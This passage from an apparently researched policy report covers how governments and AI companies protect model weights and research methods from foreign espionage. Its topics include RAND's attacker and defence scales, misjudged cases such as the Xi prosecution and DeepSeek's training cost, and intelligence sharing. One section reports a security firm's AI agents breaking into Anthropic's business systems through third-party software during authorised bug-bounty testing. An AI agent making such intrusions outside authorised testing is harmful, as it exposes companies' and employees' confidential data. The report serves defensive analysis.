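The Commerce office may not open for some time. The Director of National Intelligence would only have to "seek to" establish it by 1 January 2028, and would need money from Congress specifically for it. The plan also relies on the NCSC to supervise the office's head and protect its classified information. Yet the Senate Intelligence Committee would authorise $568 million for the unclassified part of the account that funds ODNI, 16% less than the $679 million in the 2026 act. Section 601 would let the Director choose the NCSC's head without a Senate vote, whereas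 the House plan kept that vote. Committee approval does not make any of this final, as the fate of the SECURE Act showed.

### Britain and South Korea

British ministers set intelligence requirements for the agencies that spy abroad and intercept communications. MI5 answers to the home secretary but has more freedom to divide its effort according to its own judgement of the threats. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published some of MI5's past allocations in its 2020 report on Russia. MI5 devoted about 20% of its effort to hostile states around the turn of the century, 3% in 2008–09, when terrorism dominated its work, and 14.5% in 2013–14. MI5 grew over that period, so a smaller share did not mean an equal fall in staff. The public can still see the balance between counterterrorism and counterintelligence more clearly from these percentages than from the FBI's combined budget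 line.

South Korea's central service, the National Intelligence Service, has more authority than the NCSC. By law, its counterintelligence work covers leaks of industrial and economic secrets. Its director issues national guidelines, and the police, military and other counterintelligence agencies base their own plans on them. Officials can see from the industry ministry's list of core technologies which companies most need attention. AI was not on the 2024 list. The service can still investigate a theft at an AI company, but officials may not know what the company has until somebody tries to steal it.

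## How officials without technical training judge the threat

The official who decides whether an AI company needs protection is more likely to be a lawyer, an investigator or a politician than someone who has trained a model. Such an official may be skilled at assessing people and documents but unable to tell whether the company's secret is worth stealing.

### What the official has to work out

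A threat assessment is an official judgement of who wants an asset, how able they are to get it, and what effect its loss would have. Each part involves both ordinary investigation and questions that need a specialist.

| Question | What a good investigator can find out | What takes technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants it? | Which services have approached the staff, and what they asked for | Whether a vague request for "efficient training methods" matches what this company has |
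| Can they get it? | Who has access, who is in debt, who travels | Whether the network controls would stop a copy, and whether the thief could use it |
| What would its loss do? | Which customers and armed forces rely on the company | Whether the method works on large models, and whether rivals already have an equivalent |

An official can multiply the three answers to estimate the expected loss. Suppose a start-up has a method that halves the computing needed to train a model. The official puts the chance that a foreign service tries to steal it at 50%, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 40%. At the average rate of progress RAND reported, the method is worth about eight months of progress, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 8, or 1.6 months. If Chinese researchers already have an equivalent, the expected loss is zero, whatever the chance of theft. If the method instead cuts the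 computing for large models tenfold, it is worth about 27 months and the expected loss rises to 5.3 months.

Counterintelligence officers may well estimate the two probabilities better than an engineer would, but they can't tell from the company's pitch which of the three values for the loss is right. In this example, the choice of value matters more than halving either probability.

### Where officials borrow expertise

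The company that owns the asset knows the most about it. Its engineers can explain what a method does, who can open the files and what an intruder touched. But they can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed, and their employer may have reasons to exaggerate the threat, such as wanting government help or tighter rules for a rival, or to play it down, such as an upcoming share sale. In January 2025, the week the Chinese company DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's store, OpenAI said there was evidence that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, according to CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025). OpenAI was not a neutral source, but the accusation could still be true, and three US agencies made a similar one against Chinese companies in September 2026.

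Intelligence reporting is the best source on who wants an asset, because it can include the foreign service's own requests. It is weaker on whether the asset matters. A source in a foreign ministry may repeat what the ministry's scientists told their superiors, which may be exaggerated. Soviet managers, for example, inflated the savings from stolen technology. If the source, the case officer and the analyst all lack technical training, an exaggeration can pass through all three and look better confirmed at the end than at the start. Agencies may also exaggerate because they have budgets to defend. They may withhold the details an outside engineer would need to check a report, since those details could expose the source.

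Officials can use government tests of what a model does to help judge the threat. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. This suggests that having the weights of the best publicly released American model would have saved V4 Pro's developer up to eight months, at least on the skills tested. But the comparison covered publicly released models, so it leaves out any more advanced models that companies had not released. A test of ability also can't show whether anyone is trying to steal the model.

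CAISI also has interests of its own. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in government, so it needs good relations with the companies it assesses. By November 2026 its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An administration that wants to show an American lead will prefer some test results to others. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and its findings can help ministers understand what a thief could do with a model. But it belongs to the government's technology department, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and its testers can examine only what a developer agrees to show them.

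Outside advisers include professors, consultants and former officials. They can speak more freely than a company or an agency, though many sell research or hope to return to government. They can also persuade with detailed scenarios that seem more likely than they are. Feith opened his testimony to Congress with an imagined Taiwan crisis in which Chinese drones rise from American farms, sabotaged data-centre equipment upsets the power grid, hackers blind US missile defences, and China's army uses a stolen frontier model against American military networks. He said pieces of each scenario had already happened. Even if each of the four had an independent 30% chance of happening, the chance of all four happening together would be less than 1%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts.

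RAND's rating scales match each grade of attacker to the defences needed to resist it. Such scales look more objective, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave users to judge which insights and adversaries matter. An official who picks the wrong grade of attacker will still get a detailed plan, but its defences won't suit the actual threat. RAND paid for the work from operating income and philanthropic gifts, so it had less reason to exaggerate than a company selling security products.

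### Choosing between experts who disagree

When two advisers disagree, the official has to choose between them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote that a novice can judge experts by their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and by whether other experts agree with them. He thought track records might be the most useful, but in counterintelligence they are the hardest to get, because much of the work is secret and nobody may ever learn which adviser was right.

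In experiments reported in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that people who could see how accurate their advisers had been gave little credit to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was costly or unavailable, confident advisers persuaded people whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying performance data about the more confident advisers.

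Opposing experts can still help a novice who can check part of what they say. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Each question had one right answer in a text that both sides could quote. A prosecutor with a file of emails has such a text, but an official comparing two views of a Chinese laboratory's progress rarely does.

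### The physicist and the pocket heater

Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, is an expert on thin films of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. He moved to the United States from China in 1989 and became a citizen. In 2006 he leased a "pocket heater", a device for making films of the superconductor magnesium diboride, from a company called STI, and agreed not to reproduce it or pass it on. According to the appeals court opinion in his later lawsuit, *Xiaoxing Xi v. Andrew Haugen* (Krause, 2023), prosecutors charged him in May 2015 with four counts of wire fraud over four emails to colleagues in China, which they said had shared the heater's technology. They also alleged that the heater had "revolutionized" its field. Armed FBI agents with a battering ram arrested him at home, and he faced up to 80 years in prison.

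The emails and schematics were about different heaters. On 21 August Xi's lawyers presented the government with affidavits from several experts, including Ward Ruby, who had co-invented the pocket heater. Conover (2015), reporting for the American Physical Society's newspaper, described the errors they found:

- The heaters Xi had discussed with his Chinese colleagues were not the pocket heater.
- The pocket heater was an adaptation of an earlier device for making another superconductor, and not a revolutionary invention.
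- Prosecutors had treated Xi's offers of further help as evidence that he meant to share the device. Those offers concerned oxide films, whereas magnesium diboride can only be made without oxygen.

A lawyer reading the emails would have seen superconductors, thin films and heaters throughout, and could easily have missed that they did not describe the pocket heater. David Larbalestier, a superconductor researcher who read about 300 pages of them, told Conover this was "obvious". Prosecutors had some reason for caution because the defence had chosen these experts, but Ruby had no obvious motive to play down his own invention or to defend someone who had stolen it.

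Prosecutors moved to drop the case on 11 September, saying "additional information" had come to their attention. They kept the option of charging Xi again and wanted time to consult their own outside experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *US dropping sale-of-secrets-to-China case against professor* (2015). Consulting those experts in April would have been much more useful.

Officials' lack of technical knowledge may not fully explain the charges against Xi. His lawsuit alleges that the lead FBI agent, Andrew Haugen, interviewed the heater's inventor before the charges, learned that the emails were unrelated to it, and told prosecutors the opposite. The appeals court assumed these claims were true to decide the legal questions, but did not rule on whether they were. TribLive's *Temple professor asks court to reinstate lawsuit against FBI* reports that Justice Department lawyers replied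 that there had been probable cause to indict Xi. If the allegation is true, the government consulted the right expert, but the inventor's answer never reached the people who decided to charge Xi.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It explained in the same paragraph that the total left out earlier research and experiments.

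The $5.6 million figure spread without that explanation. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Within days investors were selling technology shares, and Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value in one day. Quartz reported the figure as the cost to train and develop a DeepSeek model. It also quoted President Trump, who welcomed the news because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less". Trump was comparing one company's final training run with other companies' entire investment programmes.

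A fair comparison is between two training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality, at 30.84 million hours on better chips. At the same $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million. DeepSeek's run therefore cost about one-eleventh as much, which is impressive but a far smaller difference than that between millions and billions.

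Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to estimate what the published figure left out. In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), they put DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history well above $500 million, and the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. These totals aren't the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek also used some of the chips to serve customers and shared them with its parent, a hedge fund that used them for trading. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, and its numbers are estimates. But its main argument, that the published figure is incomplete, doesn't depend on them, because DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded research.

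Even a small part of model development can use a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, describes a test of four settings for one phase of training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or nearly 37,000 chip-hours in total. That is more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's official post-training. The comparison is rough because the chips and methods differ, but it illustrates how much computing a final total can omit.

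Some politicians in Washington wondered whether China was telling the truth about DeepSeek. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asking "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Senator John Cornyn said someone had suggested to him that China might be lying, or might have found a technology that needed fewer chips and less electricity.

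A specialist could have tested the suspicion with simple arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. At six operations per weight for each fragment, training required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at standard precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek probably reported the figure honestly, and many readers had misunderstood what it measured.

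The misunderstanding affects what a government should protect. A foreign developer would have gained little by stealing a comparable American model if $5.6 million had bought everything. But if the research before the final run cost hundreds of millions, a laboratory's records of failed experiments are worth guarding as well as its weights. The number also left the argument over chips unsettled. Lawmakers and technology companies responded by calling for tighter export controls, according to Mintz's *DeepSeek’s rise creates urgency and uncertainty* (2025), while *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as evidence that such controls cannot completely stop progress. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem had never been money, but the chip bans.

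### How much expertise governments have

The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, wrote detailed technical studies for US congressional committees until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has had a science and technology team since 2019 that does some of the same work. But a senator who needs an answer the same day, as Warner and Cornyn did, still depends on personal staff and the people who happen to call that morning.

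The agencies have had trouble hiring technical staff. In July 2015, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not filled all its computer scientist positions and that five of its 56 field offices had no computer scientists on their cyber task forces. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, called the lack of skilled people the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI. Both findings are old, and the NSA employs many mathematicians. The public record does not show how often technical staff take part in decisions about which companies to protect.

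CAISI could supply some of the missing knowledge, but it is tiny and has no permanent leader. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that its last director left in July after three months and the head of NIST was filling in. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

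In October 2026, a new task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta. That should be long enough to collect experts' views, but it leaves little time to check which of those experts have been right before.

### Why officials seldom learn from mistakes

An official who underestimates the threat may never find out, because a theft can go unnoticed, and if the victim later loses its lead, that can look like ordinary competition. An official who sees no thefts may conclude that the precautions are working, or that nobody is trying to steal anything.

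The consequences of a false alarm fall on someone other than the official who raises it. After Xi's arrest, Temple placed him on paid leave and he lost his post as head of department. He said the university had told him to stay off campus, which it denied, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A year later Temple professor haunted by spying allegations* (2016). He had nine funded research projects at the time and worried that delays would prevent their renewal. The appeals court ruled that he could not sue Haugen personally for damages. It revived his claims against the United States, but taxpayers would pay if he won. The lower court had also found no "clearly established right to expert validation" of the science behind an arrest, so an agent who never consults a physicist faces little personal legal risk.

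These conditions affect officials differently. An official who fears becoming known for missing the next Klaus Fuchs has reason to overreact, while one who has never seen a confirmed theft has reason to relax. Both get little of the feedback that would improve their next judgement.

Mistakes in public cases are sometimes corrected. Prosecutors had recently dropped cases against two scientists at the drug company Eli Lilly and against Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, and 22 members of Congress asked the attorney general to investigate whether race had played a part in Chen's case. The Justice Department denied that it had. Outsiders could see the pattern because criminal charges leave a public record, whereas a company can quietly turn away a foreign-born engineer without leaving one. Similarly, the DeepSeek error lasted only days because anyone could read the original paper and publish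 an objection. Far fewer people could have noticed the same mistake in a secret assessment.

### Experts, reviewers and recorded forecasts

After the Xi and Chen cases collapsed, the Justice Department began requiring experienced national security prosecutors in Washington to oversee espionage cases, as Chan reported in 2016. *National Security*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, now requires local prosecutors to get approval from Washington for any prosecution under a list of national security laws, and to consult specialists there before an arrest, a search warrant or an indictment. Wire fraud, the charge against Xi, is not on the list, but the manual gives it as an example of a charge that can affect national security and so require consultation.

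That would send a case like Xi's to more experienced lawyers, who still might not know that oxygen ruins a magnesium diboride film. The approval and consultation rules do not require a scientist. In 2022 Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, promised closer supervision of academic cases when he ended the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions that critics accused of bias. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said reviewers would assess evidence of intent, how much any false statement had mattered, and the connection to national or economic security, which are also mostly legal tests.

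There is little evidence on whether the extra review works, partly because nobody outside the department can count the weak cases that reviewers stopped. They did not stop the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom prosecutors charged in January 2021 over undisclosed links to China. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning from the Energy Department that he had not been obliged to disclose those links. The mistake concerned grant paperwork rather than physics, but an early conversation with the people who ran the grants could have prevented it.

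Larbalestier wanted experts to check the technical details before prosecutors filed charges rather than after. A physicist could read 300 pages in only a few days, but consulting one would carry some risk, because in a small field the expert may know the suspect, compete with him or accidentally disclose information. Prosecutors could reduce that risk by using scientists with security clearances at national laboratories, or by asking about a diagram without naming its author.

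Permanent technical staff could catch mistakes before anybody opens a case. The closest historical evidence is the Pentagon's judgment that the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, got better results partly because of its scientific orientation. The Senate's proposed Commerce office would try something similar with that department's technical experts. Xi's allegation about the inventor's interview suggests that, in any such arrangement, the specialist should speak directly to whoever makes the decision. Advisers on loan from AI companies would know the most, but they might own shares in a company that the decision affects.

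Recorded forecasts would give officials some of the feedback they lack. An official writes down a probability and a deadline, and someone later scores the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident forecasts that turn out wrong score worst. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

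The evidence for scoring forecasts is better than the evidence for the other remedies, though it comes from forecasts about politics rather than technology. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them quite accurate and, if anything, too cautious. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports that a short training course improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

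Nobody can check the accuracy of a forecast about a theft that is never discovered, but officials can forecast its consequences. For example, they could record their estimate of the chance that a Chinese laboratory will publish an equivalent of a particular American training method within a year. If one does, they may never learn whether the laboratory stole the idea or developed it independently, but they will know how long the method stayed secret.

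## Securing models and research methods inside companies

Managers who accept that a foreign service wants something their company has must still decide how much protection they need. Measures that stop a casual hacker will do little against a state, and the stronger ones that might work can slow the company's own research. The most detailed public guide to this choice is a pair of linked scales from RAND that match attackers to defences. RAND applied them to model weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic insights in 2026.

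### Five attackers and five defences

RAND grades an attack by its operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind it. A company at a given security level (SL) can probably stop attacks with the same OC number, so a company at SL4 can probably stop an OC4 attack. Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | What the level adds for weights (SL) | What it adds for insights (SL) |
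|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, access controls, a modern cloud provider | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Informal need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
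| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices or removable drives |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, checks on investors | Soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
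| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with decades of state infrastructure | A completely disconnected network, supervised access for everyone | Vetted staff, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment |

The same intelligence service can appear at two levels on the scale. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations those states care about most. A company therefore needs to know how badly a state wants its secrets, as well as how capable the state is.

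RAND puts disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs in the same class, OC3, because it judged that robust protection against either requires a similar investment. The protective measures only partly overlap, so a company at SL3 needs both sets.

None of the levels guarantees protection. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that will probably stop "most" standard operations by leading states, and a state can try again. If a company has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt and a state makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

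Companies can improve those odds by making an attacker defeat several defences in a row. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attack in 100, four would let through one in 10,000, and eight one in 100 million. Real layers are seldom so independent, since one administrator may hold the keys to several.

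### Adding research methods to the scale

Insights are harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to obtain them, in nine categories including software flaws, suppliers and the recruitment of staff. They took 38 of these from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones mostly arise because people talk about insights and display them on screens. They include drawing an expert out in conversation, learning from former employees, and watching or listening to people at work.

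The experts thought even the weakest attackers could use several of the 44 routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff. These attacks succeed mainly because companies are careless, so an expensive shielded room is a poor purchase for a company that still leaves passwords in its code.

Compartmentalisation is the main addition. At SL2, teams informally keep sensitive work to themselves. At SL3, the company writes down who belongs to each compartment, requires separate non-disclosure agreements and monitors what passes between compartments. At SL4, encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, so even an administrator in one cannot read another's files. At SL5, the most sensitive compartments have their own staff and buy equipment through separate channels.

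The risk that a method leaks depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each person who knows a method has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 2,000 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Better vetting that halved each person's chance of leaking it would reduce the total to 63%, while limiting the method to 50 people would reduce it to about 5%. For any small leak rate, cutting the number of people by a factor of 40 reduces the total risk far more than halving the risk from each person.

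An AI coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may undo this work by revealing a secret to an employee outside the compartment. At SL4, a company bans assistants that run on outside servers. It can run its own model in-house instead, but it still has to stop the model from reading files the user isn't allowed to see.

Companies can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that wants SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its insights, because it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. Protecting insights more strongly than weights is harder to justify, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

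### What the experts' ratings measure

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It asked them to score each of 38 attack routes from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then showed the experts its draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. RAND used them to assign each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose corresponding attacker could plausibly use the route that the measure blocks, and then adjusted the levels in further discussions.

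Twenty experts took part in the 2026 study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk, and the researchers converted the combined answers into five-point scores. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at greater length. They compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to look for levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

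Scores from yes-or-no answers measure agreement better than probability, because an attack that all 20 experts consider barely possible can score as high as one they all consider easy. The experts were also probably better at judging whether a measure would stop a spy than how it would affect a laboratory's research. Four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three on human intelligence, but only one listed AI research as a specialty and only one listed AI safety.

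Neither study tested the levels by attacking companies that had reached them, so nobody can say how often a company at SL3 stops an OC3 attack. Public cases don't show this either. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of public attacks would therefore make states look less capable than they are, but outsiders can't check the experts' impressions.

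The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. In 2024, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. In 2026, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, whereas most from intelligence agencies considered them essential. Both groups may have been generalising from the attacks they had seen. The scales work well as a checklist for finding missing basic protections, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular company could keep out a determined state.

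### Why the top levels need a government

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible, partly because companies lacked hardware that could serve a model to customers while keeping its weights sufficiently isolated. It expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company may need such help even for SL4.

Companies need government help to vet staff because they can check an applicant's references, but only a government can check the name against its secret files on foreign intelligence services. Compartmentalizing access at SL4 limits what a planted employee can reach but does little to identify them.

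Buildings can also leak information. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, and sound carries through windows, so a well-equipped intelligence service may learn something without entering. A shielded facility for SL5 requires specialised construction and a demanding accreditation process, possibly with government involvement. This can take years, so a company that waits for a confirmed threat before it starts building will get its protection too late.

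Companies also have trouble checking their supply chains. They can audit software but may not be able to tell whether somebody altered a chip or a network device before delivery. Buying through separate channels limits the damage from one compromised supplier. An intelligence agency may know which supplier to avoid.

Only governments can credibly threaten to punish a foreign state for theft. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national deterrence strategy as the field's most important task and better sharing of threat information second. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could increase demand for Irregular's services. This is a reason for caution about its call for more testing and auditing, but much less of a reason for caution about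 deterrence, because Irregular cannot sell that.

### What companies have done

The companies' own statements tend to be brief. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and a rule that two people had to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic said it had designed the controls chiefly against sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to OC3. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, although RAND counts insiders in OC3. According to Constantin, Anthropic more recently told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

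The newspaper also reported on security measures at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI has closed off some areas of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and has separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. In August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles and set up an advisory council whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

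Closed buildings and restricted meeting rooms resemble the compartments RAND describes at SL3, but they don't show that a company has reached that level, because outsiders can't see whether copies of its secrets are stored on unprotected servers. Physical barriers also do little against network attacks or people authorized to enter.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Cathedral, founded that year by four former staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, was working under Anthropic's programme for outsiders who look for security flaws. Its agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According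 to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said that model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude remained out of reach. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and failing to disclose all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) adds that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Neither company has named the software suppliers, which makes the dispute over severity hard to settle.

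If Anthropic's account is right, the case is mildly reassuring about weights, because an intruder in the sales and personnel systems could not reach them. It is more worrying for research methods, which staff discuss in messages and meetings. A foreign service could also use salary and job-offer data to find employees with a reason to accept money. According to Crónica Viva, Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone.

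The speed of the intrusion also raises a problem for RAND's scale, which measures attackers partly by human working time. An operation of less than 12 hours looks like the work of an OC1 or OC2 attacker, but a team of AI agents may do overnight what would have taken an experienced person weeks. If so, a small group with a modest budget can now attempt operations that used to require an organisation, and companies need higher security levels against the same opponents.

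### How governments share what they know

An intelligence agency can learn that foreign hackers are discussing a particular company long before the company notices a threat. Passing on the warning is difficult because its details may reveal how the agency found out. Officials can brief employees who hold security clearances, or they can remove the sensitive details and send a general warning. A general warning reaches more people, but a security team can do little if it learns only that a foreign state is interested in AI.

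The NSA's AI Security Center is the main American channel for this work. Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, S. 4615, would create a pilot titled "Artificial intelligence exploitation guard and intelligence sharing". Section 704 would give the NSA centre additional functions. Section 710 covers the process by which officials decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it secret for spying. That choice matters to AI companies because the agency that helps defend them may also want to exploit flaws in software they use.

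Britain puts more emphasis on advice that companies can use without a security clearance. Its National Protective Security Authority and National Cyber Security Centre publish Secure Innovation, free guidance for start-ups. In October 2023, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a shared version with five principles: know the threats, and secure the business environment, products, partnerships and growth. A ten-person company can follow this advice without a security department, but won't learn from it about specific threats, such as someone targeting its chief engineer.

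On 8 December 2026, *The Washington Post*, citing one current and two former officials, reported that a new CIA unit was giving American AI companies top-secret intelligence on China's AI progress and the targets of Chinese spies. Two of the officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as participants, according to Stan. The *Post* could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026).

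### The rule against spying for companies

American agencies have long had a policy against giving companies foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage. President Obama wrote it into a 2014 directive on electronic spying, which let agencies collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security but not to help American businesses compete. President Biden's 2022 order on the same subject repeated the restriction. In 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial benefit. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise.

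Supporters of the CIA briefings argue that the old rule puts American companies at a disadvantage. According to The Express Tribune, US officials say China has used its intelligence services to obtain American technology and pass it to Chinese companies. Commercial and national security purposes are also harder to separate in AI than in most industries, since the same model can write advertisements and find flaws in a military network.

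Giving secrets to companies would create problems. The CIA would have to choose which companies to help, and the five that officials named are already among the largest, so a start-up with better ideas might fall further behind. Each briefing would add people who could expose a source in China. A company that built a product on a stolen method could face lawsuits abroad. American prosecutors would find it harder to condemn economic espionage if their own government were giving companies rivals' secrets.

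Much of what officials described would not require ending the rule. Telling a company that Chinese spies want its chip designs is ordinary counterintelligence. A broad assessment of China's progress is similar to the comparisons that American government testers have published. Giving a company a Chinese laboratory's unpublished training method would clearly break with past practice, but the public reports do not establish that the CIA has done this. The government could lower the risk by sharing warnings widely and keeping stolen methods to itself.

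China did not draw such distinctions in its response. Mao Ning accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets and said such moves undermined fair competition and disrupted global trade. She said China would protect its businesses' "legitimate rights and interests", but did not say how in the remarks Stan quoted.

### What compartments cost research and safety

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and compartments make this harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the SL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments as particularly difficult for AI research. Their experts mostly agreed that strict measures were useful against strong attackers but expensive for the company. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much research compartments prevent, so managers have to guess how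 much they would lose.

Secrecy can also hide dangers from people who would recognise them. During the Manhattan Project, the army told workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, very little about the material they handled. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, a visiting scientist realised that the workers might store enough enriched uranium together to start a chain reaction. The Los Alamos laboratory sent Feynman to help. He recalled that the officers let him explain the physics only after he told them the laboratory could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Similarly, a safety researcher who cannot see how a company trains its model may not realise that a new method makes the model's behaviour harder to monitor.

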